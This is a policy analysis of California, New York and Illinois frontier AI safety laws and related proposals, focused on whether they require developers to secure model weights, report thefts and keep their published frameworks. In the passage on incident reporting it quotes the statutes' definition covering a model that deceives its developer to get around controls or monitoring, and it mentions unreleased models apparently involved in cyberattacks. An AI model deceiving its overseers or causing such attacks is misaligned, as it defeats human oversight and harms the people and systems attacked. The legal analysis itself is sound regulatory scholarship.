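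Companies' own interest in protecting their model weights is a weaker motive for defending against governments. RAND argues that companies in a race will invest too little in stopping state attackers. Strict security slows research and costs money, and a company that adopts it alone falls behind rivals that do not. If a foreign government steals the weights, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Companies' resistance to security rules also weakens the argument that their own motives are enough. If they already protected their weights well enough, a rule requiring them to do so would cost them little beyond the inspection. Their resistance suggests that they expect to have to do more, although they may also dislike inspectors and liability.

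### Secrecy and national security

A legislature can require strong security while keeping the details of a company's defenses private. SB 1047, for example, would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety protocols and audit reports and exempted those documents from California's public records law. The danger of publicizing a company's defenses, which people sometimes cite as a reason to keep the law away from security, is therefore a weak reason to rely mainly on disclosure. Confidential inspection carries its own risk, because an agency that collects descriptions of every developer's weak points becomes a target for the same spies who target the developers.

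The remaining argument is that catastrophic risks, such as biological and nuclear weapons, are best left to federal policymakers, who have more information and the security clearances to weigh the tradeoffs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *AI Policy Contagion*, which lists the California and New York laws among misguided state mandates. The argument is especially strong for security, because a state agency does not know which foreign intelligence services are targeting which company.

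Newsom rejected this view in his message vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that California had a role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. RAND has published the protections in SL2 and SL3, so a state could require them without classified information. The argument for leaving security to the federal government is strongest at SL4 and SL5, and it depends on how likely the federal government is to act.

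R Street also criticizes disclosure itself. Its 2025 column on SB 53, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, says such rules focus on paperwork errors, favor companies with powerful lobbyists, and help competitors in less regulated places. It adds that publishing detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The columnist says ChatGPT largely wrote the passage containing that last point, though he accepts its summary.

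SB 53 addresses the worry about exposure fairly well by letting companies redact what they need to protect. The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because a company can file every document on time and still have poor security, and the state could fine a well-protected company for a late report. Supporters of binding security rules make much the same criticism but conclude that the law should demand more, while R Street wants government to regulate as little as possible.

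### Arnold's case for binding security

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, wrote his article in August 2025 partly as a reply to Anthropic's proposal. He has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, and he calls mandatory transparency a reasonable middle ground in a difficult political climate. But he thinks it addresses the wrong problem, because a document describing how a company assesses risk does not deter a foreign intelligence service that wants the company's model weights. He sees the leading AI companies as strategic targets that still operate like ordinary technology companies.

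His main evidence of weakness comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm with ties to the federal government. It describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, and Chinese-made components that could give the Chinese government access. It also describes a way to work out a model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption, though Arnold notes that this example involves a small model. Some of the evidence concerns sabotage rather than theft, and outsiders cannot check the judgment that China probably already has access to important intellectual property, including weights.

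His central argument does not depend on those details. If the danger is espionage, a law has to strengthen the defences a thief faces, and publishing a framework does not do that directly. Disclosure might help indirectly, if customers, investors or an attorney general hold the company to what it wrote.

Arnold proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would remain largely unregulated, apart from perhaps a little public disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information and undergo evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would need something close to military security, including government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearance for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.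 A model's tier would depend on abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, and a task force of company executives, scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers.

Sorting models by ability avoids the fault that Newsom found in SB 1047, because a small but dangerous model would fall into a high tier. But someone would have to measure abilities such as strategic planning reliably enough to attach legal duties to the result, and Anthropic says the methods for doing so go out of date within months. The pace of change is therefore a more serious problem for deciding which models to protect than for deciding how to protect them.

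Another objection to security duties is their cost. Arnold argues that federal partnerships should pay part of it, making security a joint investment rather than a burden on companies, but he doesn't estimate how much. He says the money would strengthen the leading AI companies financially, and smaller competitors might reasonably object to that. A small company whose model was placed in the top tier would need staff with security clearances and an audited data center. Without a subsidy, it might have to sell or abandon the model.

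His plan would also make it harder for the public to learn about the most dangerous models. If a model and the methods behind it are state secrets, independent researchers cannot easily test it, and employees who warn the public may risk prosecution. A legislature could reduce this problem by classifying the defenses and the weights but requiring the company to publish what the model can do. Arnold's middle tier combines secrecy and transparency in roughly this way, but he does not explain how much of that transparency the top tier would keep.

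Security rules are hardest to apply to developers who publish their weights. No rule can secure a file that anyone may download, so requiring security for such a model amounts to banning its publication. SB 1047 raised a similar problem. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep copies and modified versions of a model from posing unreasonable risks, including some versions fine-tuned by other people. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what others might do with them. Supporters of open models saw this as a threat to research and competition. The bill's defenders could answer that a freely available model is equally dangerous whether its developer published it or failed to protect it.

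### How positions moved in 2026

Anthropic changed its position within a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach when the risks were unclear, but that "now the risks are clearly here" and it was time for binding regulation. He put the most emphasis on what the company's own Mythos Preview model had revealed about AI's danger to cybersecurity. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers, and asked for rules that included strong security standards for model weights.

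The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay adds the security duty that the 2025 template lacked. Developers would have to maintain a security program that protects weights, training systems and internal processes against both outsiders and insiders. They would also have to describe the program publicly in general terms, give a government agency detailed documents on request, and regularly hire or assign people to try to break in. Anthropic reasons that testing a model before release achieves little if someone can steal the weights.

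| | SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic's template (2025) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | The largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
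| **Duty to protect weights** | Reasonable protections suited to the model's risks | None | A security program scaled to the consequences of a breach |
| **Outside checks** | Annual audit of all duties | None | Independent evaluation of risks, and break-in tests whose findings go to an agency in summary |
| **Power over release** | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | None | Several options for blocking or deterring release |

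On security, the June 2026 framework is closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to Anthropic's own July 2025 template. Both impose a duty to protect that is tied to the danger, but neither specifies a security level such as SL3, so regulators would still have to decide how much protection is enough.

Events in the summer of 2026 pushed the debate toward what happens inside companies. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still unreleased, and MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law should govern research and testing as well as release. Nobody stole model weights in these incidents, so a rule against theft would not necessarily have prevented them. But the incidents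 weaken the case for relying on reports that companies publish when they release a model, because the harm came before release.

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals asked the Senate for binding rules. In their letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set the standards, independent auditors to check every advanced developer, and states to remain free to go further. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's frontier AI law, also signed. The signatories asked for safety standards in general and did not specify how well companies should protect their model weights, so Congress could follow the letter and still leave security requirements vague.

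Amodei's attention also shifted, to the pace of AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All but the first go well beyond publishing documents. None of the five is about protecting model weights, although outside evaluators could help check security if the law required it.

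These proposals have not yet produced a consensus, and Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) reported in the conservative magazine *National Review* that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, according to Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump can veto what they pass. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favor light rules and welcomes that. Disclosure rules could therefore remain the easiest to enact, even though Anthropic, one of their main corporate advocates, has decided that they are insufficient.

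### Why disclosure prevailed, and whether it should have

Politics explains the pattern better than any special feature of security does. Legislators mostly dropped other binding duties too, which would be surprising if they had avoided security duties because defenses are secret or because espionage is a federal matter. The newer state bills left out the kill switch. New York removed a ban on high-risk releases and a requirement for outside evaluation, and California also removed an outside evaluation requirement from SB 53. None of these provisions would have exposed a company's defenses, but all of them required companies to do more than describe their own practices. CSIS attributes much of their disappearance to industry opposition.

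After California enacted a modest law, SB 53, it became the model for other states. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill moved quickly toward SB 53's final text. Illinois is a partial exception. Its law kept the requirement for outside evaluation, which shows that a state could still require more after 2025, at least on checking.

The arguments about pace and missing information probably mattered too. Newsom used both in his veto message, and Amodei says they shaped Anthropic's position. These arguments gave politicians a respectable reason to choose disclosure, the option companies opposed least, though it is hard to tell how many would have chosen it anyway.

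The same arguments help justify starting with disclosure of what models can do, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which tests would matter, and a strict rule might have addressed the wrong danger. They also help justify caution about SL5, which no company could have reached in 2024. But they give little support for omitting a basic duty to protect weights, because RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels, and a duty worded like the one in SB 1047 could have become more demanding as models became more dangerous.

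Supporters of disclosure still have a good practical defense, because SB 53 became law and can be amended, while SB 1047 was never enacted and so never protected anyone's weights. The strength of that defense depends on whether legislators treat the disclosure laws as a first step. Anthropic treated them that way, and by June 2026 it was asking for the security duty that its own template had left out.

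## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

California's law came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the texts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its central duties begin a year later. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News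 Illinois.

The three enacted laws share whole paragraphs and differ mainly in their deadlines, checks and enforcement. They are California's SB 53 (in AGORA's copy), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
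| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Summaries of internal-use risk** | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
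| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Annual third-party audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Office that receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| **Registration with the state** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
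| **What a federal rule can replace** | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

### Which developers have duties

Each statute has two tiers. Any company that trains or begins to train a frontier model must publish basic facts when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write a framework and assess their models under it. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes affiliates' revenue and revenue from outside AI. A small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation is therefore in the upper tier, while a well-funded start-up with few customers is not.

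The main penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report an incident, but if it failed to, the attorney general could not seek the penalty that a larger company would face. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

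The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by knowledge distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs) if that training cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 rewrite dropped both cost tests and the distillation clause. A company can now distill a capable model cheaply and stay outside the Act, unless the new model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

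The rewritten Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which probably includes any widely used model. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a state research consortium. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

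New York and Illinois also adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold in New York's original RAISE Act was 100. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

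### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. Four concern the model's dangers: the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting precautions, the review of those precautions before release or extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use. The other six concern how the company runs its safety program: its use of recognized standards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and its updates to the framework.

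California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This gives New York's regulator a somewhat better basis for rejecting a vague document, although the state's law does not define how much detail is enough. Successive summaries on CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025) show that California legislators deleted a similar requirement for "specific detail" before they passed the bill.

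The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes set no standard for the justification, so a company can use this process to weaken a commitment.

A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic facts in the report include the release date, the supported languages and a way for the public to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a model card or system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model. Illinois also requires large developers' summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

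A company does not have to issue a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally, or shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. These summaries should cover unreleased models like those behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026. But how much the state learns depends on which assessments the company carries out, and the company largely determines that in its own framework.

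### Reporting incidents

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

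A developer must report the deceptive model even if nobody has been harmed, but must report the other three kinds of event only after some harm has occurred.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

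A developer's incident report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Members of the public can also file reports. The states exempt developers' reports from public records requests, but each state must issue an annual summary without company names. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Employees, auditors and enforcement

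California and Illinois protect employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence such an employee for reporting a violation of the state's law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

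Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists stronger internal reporting and a ban on local AI rules among Illinois's additions. California's SB 53 already had a nearly identical internal reporting channel and a ban on local rules about catastrophic risk. In court, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, SB 53 also requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

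Illinois is the first state to require an audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework and transparency duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

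The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the statute and its own framework, which is narrower than testing whether the model is safe.

An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill included both audits and employee protections, but legislators cut them before the bill passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also places the removal of the audit in an amendment before the March 2026 rewrite. Cooley lists both among the provisions that the rewrite removed, but the text that Hochul signed in December contained neither. The rewrite did remove the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable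 risk of critical harm, the original Act's term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

New York now has the regulator with the broadest powers. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks to it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power. California's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to California's arrangement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them.

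New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts. It contains nothing about security unless the regulator asks for more. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. New York's office opened registration in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

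In all three states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large frontier developer that does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, the attorney general can also seek penalties from a developer that does not have the audit done. New York's original RAISE Act allowed much larger penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance. The rewritten penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, though other state laws may still allow such an order.

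### The clause on securing weights

Each statute has one clause that deals directly with how a developer protects its models. California's SB 53 requires the framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The New York and Illinois laws repeat this clause word for word.

The clause sets no level of protection. It does not name the attackers a developer should be able to stop, require particular measures or even use the word "reasonable". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, and the enacted text added none for security.

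A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This is the closest the laws come to an outside benchmark. A company could commit in its framework to NIST's security requirements or RAND's SL3, and would then have to keep that commitment. But the statutes do not specify which standards to use or how many, so a company could also commit to very little.

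The word "unreleased" also limits the clause, and none of the statutes defines it. It clearly excludes weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, which no one can secure. It is less clear whether it covers the weights of a model that customers use through a website while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The best reading is that it does, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model. A developer could argue the opposite, since the same statutes use "release date" for the day a model became available. If that argument succeeded, the clause would stop applying to a model's weights just as the model went into wide use.

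The clause also covers only the alteration or transfer of weights, and a person can misuse a model without doing either. A developer could leave out of this part of its framework unauthorized use like that reported at Anthropic in April 2026. It could also leave out training methods and other know-how that a competitor or foreign government might want. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was a little broader, because it would have required large developers to describe their general cybersecurity practices as well as how they secured unreleased weights.

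Only large frontier developers need a framework, so smaller ones do not have to describe their security. The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk. A thief gets the same model whether or not the company that trained it earned $500 million last year, and a young company is likely to have a smaller security team. The exemption makes more sense as a way to spare new companies paperwork, but a rule requiring basic protection could have cost them less than a full framework.

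The definition of catastrophic risk applies to security less directly. It covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, as well as its use or release, so a poorly guarded model could count as a catastrophic risk if a thief might use it to help cause mass deaths. A large developer that publicly called its management of that risk strong, while knowing it was weak, could violate the ban on false statements. California and New York also included a finding that public safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding helps explain why the legislatures acted, but it does not create a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

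All three laws require state officials to protect the summaries of model risks they receive from developers, but none sets a standard for how developers must protect the models themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to protect developers' reports on internal use from unauthorized access. Illinois imposes the same duty on its agency and attorney general, and New York requires its office to take reasonable precautions.

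### What New York's original Act required

The RAISE Act of December 2025 came closer to a security rule. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for models within the developer's control. These protections had to be enough, if they worked as planned, to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

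The definition of a safety and security protocol required the protections themselves to be reasonable, so this was more than a disclosure rule, despite the word "describe". A document that candidly described weak defenses would not have qualified, and a developer that deployed a model without a qualifying protocol would have broken the law. The developer also had to implement the protocol. Americans for Responsible Innovation read the Act this way and credited it with requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. That reading is fair, although no court ever tested it.

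| | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must describe** | Reasonable cybersecurity protections | Its cybersecurity practices |
| **What they protect** | Frontier models within its control | Unreleased model weights |
| **Against what** | Unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm | Unauthorized modification or transfer |
| **Attackers it must consider** | Sophisticated actors included | Insiders and outsiders, with no level of skill given |
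| **Must it follow the document?** | Yes | Yes |

The rewrite strengthened the security provisions in one way, by expressly mentioning insiders, whom RAND's experts considered a major threat. In most other respects it requires less. The most important change was from "reasonable protections" to "practices". The attorney general could have challenged the quality of a company's defenses under the old wording, but can now challenge only whether the company described them in enough detail and followed the description.

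The original Act still had weaknesses. It set no security level, so a court would have had to decide what was reasonable against a foreign intelligence service. Its duty also took effect only at deployment, whereas SB 1047's would have applied before training. The earlier print of the bill partly dealt with this by requiring a company about to become a large developer to have its cybersecurity protections in place before training began, but legislators removed that provision along with the audits.

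New York's regulator could partly make up for this by issuing rules. It could probably require large developers to send it fuller, confidential accounts of how they guard their weights, because the Act allows additional reporting. A rule requiring SL3 would be harder to justify as a way to "implement" the Act, which doesn't require developers to reach any security level. Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Such a requirement would probably need a new law.

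### When a theft becomes reportable

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer does not have to report the theft of its best unreleased model's weights if nobody has been hurt. All three laws count unauthorized copying of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The 24-hour rule does not clearly close the gap, because it covers only critical safety incidents that put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading, a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured, so the danger of a first injury does not trigger the duty to report. A cautious company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to notify someone. The incident clauses alone do not require developers to report every theft of weights, but a large developer that promised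 to do so in its framework would be bound by that promise.

Large financial losses might also make a theft reportable. If the stolen model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the report would come too late to help prevent the attack.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were stricter. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 53 required any unauthorized access to, modification of or copying of a model's weights to be reported within 15 days, with no condition about harm. New York's original Act required a report within 72 hours if weights were stolen, accidentally released or accessed without permission in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".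 It applied the same rule to unauthorized use of a frontier model, so it might have covered a breach like the one reported at Anthropic.

There is a reasonable case for putting some condition on reporting. Under California's July 2025 draft, a company might have had to file a report because an engineer opened a file without the right permission, and a state office with few staff could have spent its time on trivial cases. But New York's original wording dealt with this by requiring a report only if the event increased the risk of serious harm. The enacted condition excludes most serious breaches as well as minor ones, because people who steal weights have good reason to use them quietly.

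The whistleblower chapter of California's statute contains a second definition, under which unauthorized access to or copying of weights also counts as an incident if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition affects which employees have protection, because the chapter covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report. A security engineer who guards weights has a good claim to be one of the protected employees, and could tell the attorney general that the company was not following the security practices in its framework. The state might receive such a report even when the developer had no duty to report the theft itself.

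### What developers may withhold

New York and Illinois copied California's redaction rule. In all three states, a developer may redact documents to keep sensitive details of its defenses from the public or to comply with another law, but it must keep the full text for five years.

The statutes do not give the regulator a routine right to read what a company redacts. New York's original Act let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see, on request, the safety and security protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so the state could judge a company's defenses without making them public. The rewritten Act still requires companies to keep the full text but drops this right of access, although the attorney general could presumably demand the text in an investigation or lawsuit.

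Illinois gives full access to the auditor but not to the state. The agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and when they ask for access, the developer may still redact on the same grounds. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, is therefore the only outsider certain to see how the developer guards its weights.

### When a federal rule can satisfy state law

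Each statute also lets a developer meet some state duties by following a federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares to the office that it will follow the federal rule satisfies the state's incident reporting section to the extent that it follows that rule, even if California does not receive the reports. New York has a similar clause but requires the developer to send copies to the state at the same time.

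These clauses differ from preemption because the state decides which federal rules qualify and the developer decides whether to use one. They also leave the framework requirement in place, so a company that reported its incidents to a federal agency would still have to describe its security practices publicly in California and New York.

Illinois lets compliance with federal rules substitute for much more of its law. Its agency must designate federal rules that meet four conditions, and a developer that follows a designated rule satisfies the whole Act to the extent that it complies with that rule. The conditions include equivalent incident reporting, equivalent third-party audits and substantially equivalent treatment of catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to send incident reports to Illinois. No condition mentions the security of model weights, so a federal rule without any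 security clause might qualify if the agency found it equivalent overall.

The federal option could also make security requirements stricter. Under all three statutes, a developer that chooses a designated federal rule and then fails to meet it violates state law, even if the rule is a guidance document that would otherwise be voluntary. If a designated federal rule called for developers to protect their weights to SL3, Illinois could penalize a large developer that chose that rule and fell short. But a developer could avoid the requirement by writing its own framework instead.

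## Can a published promise make a developer secure its models?

A published promise can bind a developer to secure its models, but only in the ways that developer has promised. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, including the part on securing unreleased model weights, and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. If the developer breaks either rule, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

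For decades, American consumer law has let the Federal Trade Commission treat a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception, and the agency has brought such cases over promises of good data security. A company can reduce that risk by promising nothing. SB 53 requires the framework to address weight security, but the company can still say very little.

### Why vague promises are safest for the developer

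Each specific commitment gives the attorney general a fact to check. Suppose a developer lets only 50 people access its model weights. If its framework states that number, the developer breaks the law by giving a fifty-first person access. If the framework says the developer "limits access to staff who need it", the developer can add people and argue that each one needed access. A careful lawyer would choose the vaguer wording even though the number is true and more reassuring. Customers may reward precision, but the reward has to outweigh the legal risk.

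The developer can also weaken its promise later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it means the attorney general must do more than show that a company's security turned out worse than the company said.

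Even a precise promise matters only if someone notices when the company breaks it. The public sees a redacted framework, and the state has no routine right to the full text. The people best placed to notice are employees, whom California and Illinois protect when they report certain violations, and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help his office understand evidence of a breach, but someone would usually still have to bring that evidence to the office.

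### A theft that injures nobody

A hypothetical developer has $600 million in annual revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer in all three states. Its framework promises to "protect unreleased weights against organized criminals", which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. In mid-2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a criminal group copies the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody dies or is injured.

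The developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states, because their incident rules cover stolen weights only after death or bodily injury. If a security engineer told the attorneys general about the theft, the engineer would probably have whistleblower protection under the AI statutes in California and Illinois, but would have to rely on other employment laws in New York.

California's attorney general could subpoena the full framework and the company's security records, then seek a penalty for failing to follow the framework. The state would argue that the company promised a result and failed to deliver it. The company would answer that no defense stops every attack and that it had promised only suitable precautions. RAND's definition of SL3 would help the company, since it describes a system that can *likely* stop criminal groups. If the thieves worked for a foreign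 intelligence service, the promise would not cover them.

New York's attorney general could make the same claim, but only if the model had some connection to the state. New York's law might not cover a model that the company trained in California and never released. If the law did apply, the attorney general could also argue that one phrase about organized criminals does not meet its requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the developer handles security.

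Illinois could bring the same claim as California and could also demand proof that the developer had hired its annual auditor. In each state, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, about fifteen hours of this company's revenue. A court might count several failures as separate violations, but the total would probably still be small compared with the cost of training the model.

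The wording of the promise would largely decide how hard the case was to prove.

| Wording in the framework | What the attorney general would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We follow leading security practices" | That nobody could reasonably call the company's practices leading |
| "We protect weights against organized criminals" | That such criminals took the weights, and that the defenses fell short of the promise |
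| "Two people approve every copy, and we tell the state of any theft within 72 hours" | One copy with a single approval, or one late report |

The last wording would also give the state a report of the theft, which the statutes do not require. It is easier to enforce because an investigator can check it against a log. A promise to stop foreign intelligence services sounds stronger, but it would lead to the same argument about whether the company had promised to succeed or only to try.

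An auditor's visit might have prevented the theft. Suppose in March the auditor had found an extra copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. If that was a material departure from the framework, the audit report would have had to describe it. The company would then have had a strong reason to move the copy, and if it did not, the attorney general would have had written evidence that the company knew about it. But if the auditor had missed the server, the company could have shown the court a clean report as evidence of good faith.

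### What developers have promised

Before SB 53 took effect, three leading developers had stated their security promises in different forms. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop, including organized cybercrime groups but not state programs that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of security controls, such as layered defenses, access management and independent security audits, without tying them to a RAND level.

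Anthropic's wording would be the easiest to apply after a theft, because it specifies which attackers it covers. Google DeepMind's highest levels are more ambitious, but its levels are recommendations, so the company could say it never promised to follow them. An inspector could check whether each of OpenAI's controls existed, but would have little basis for saying how strong each one had to be.

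Anthropic's policy also shows how easily a developer can change its own standard. In May 2025, days before it first applied ASL-3, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish and justify the change, but would not have prevented it.

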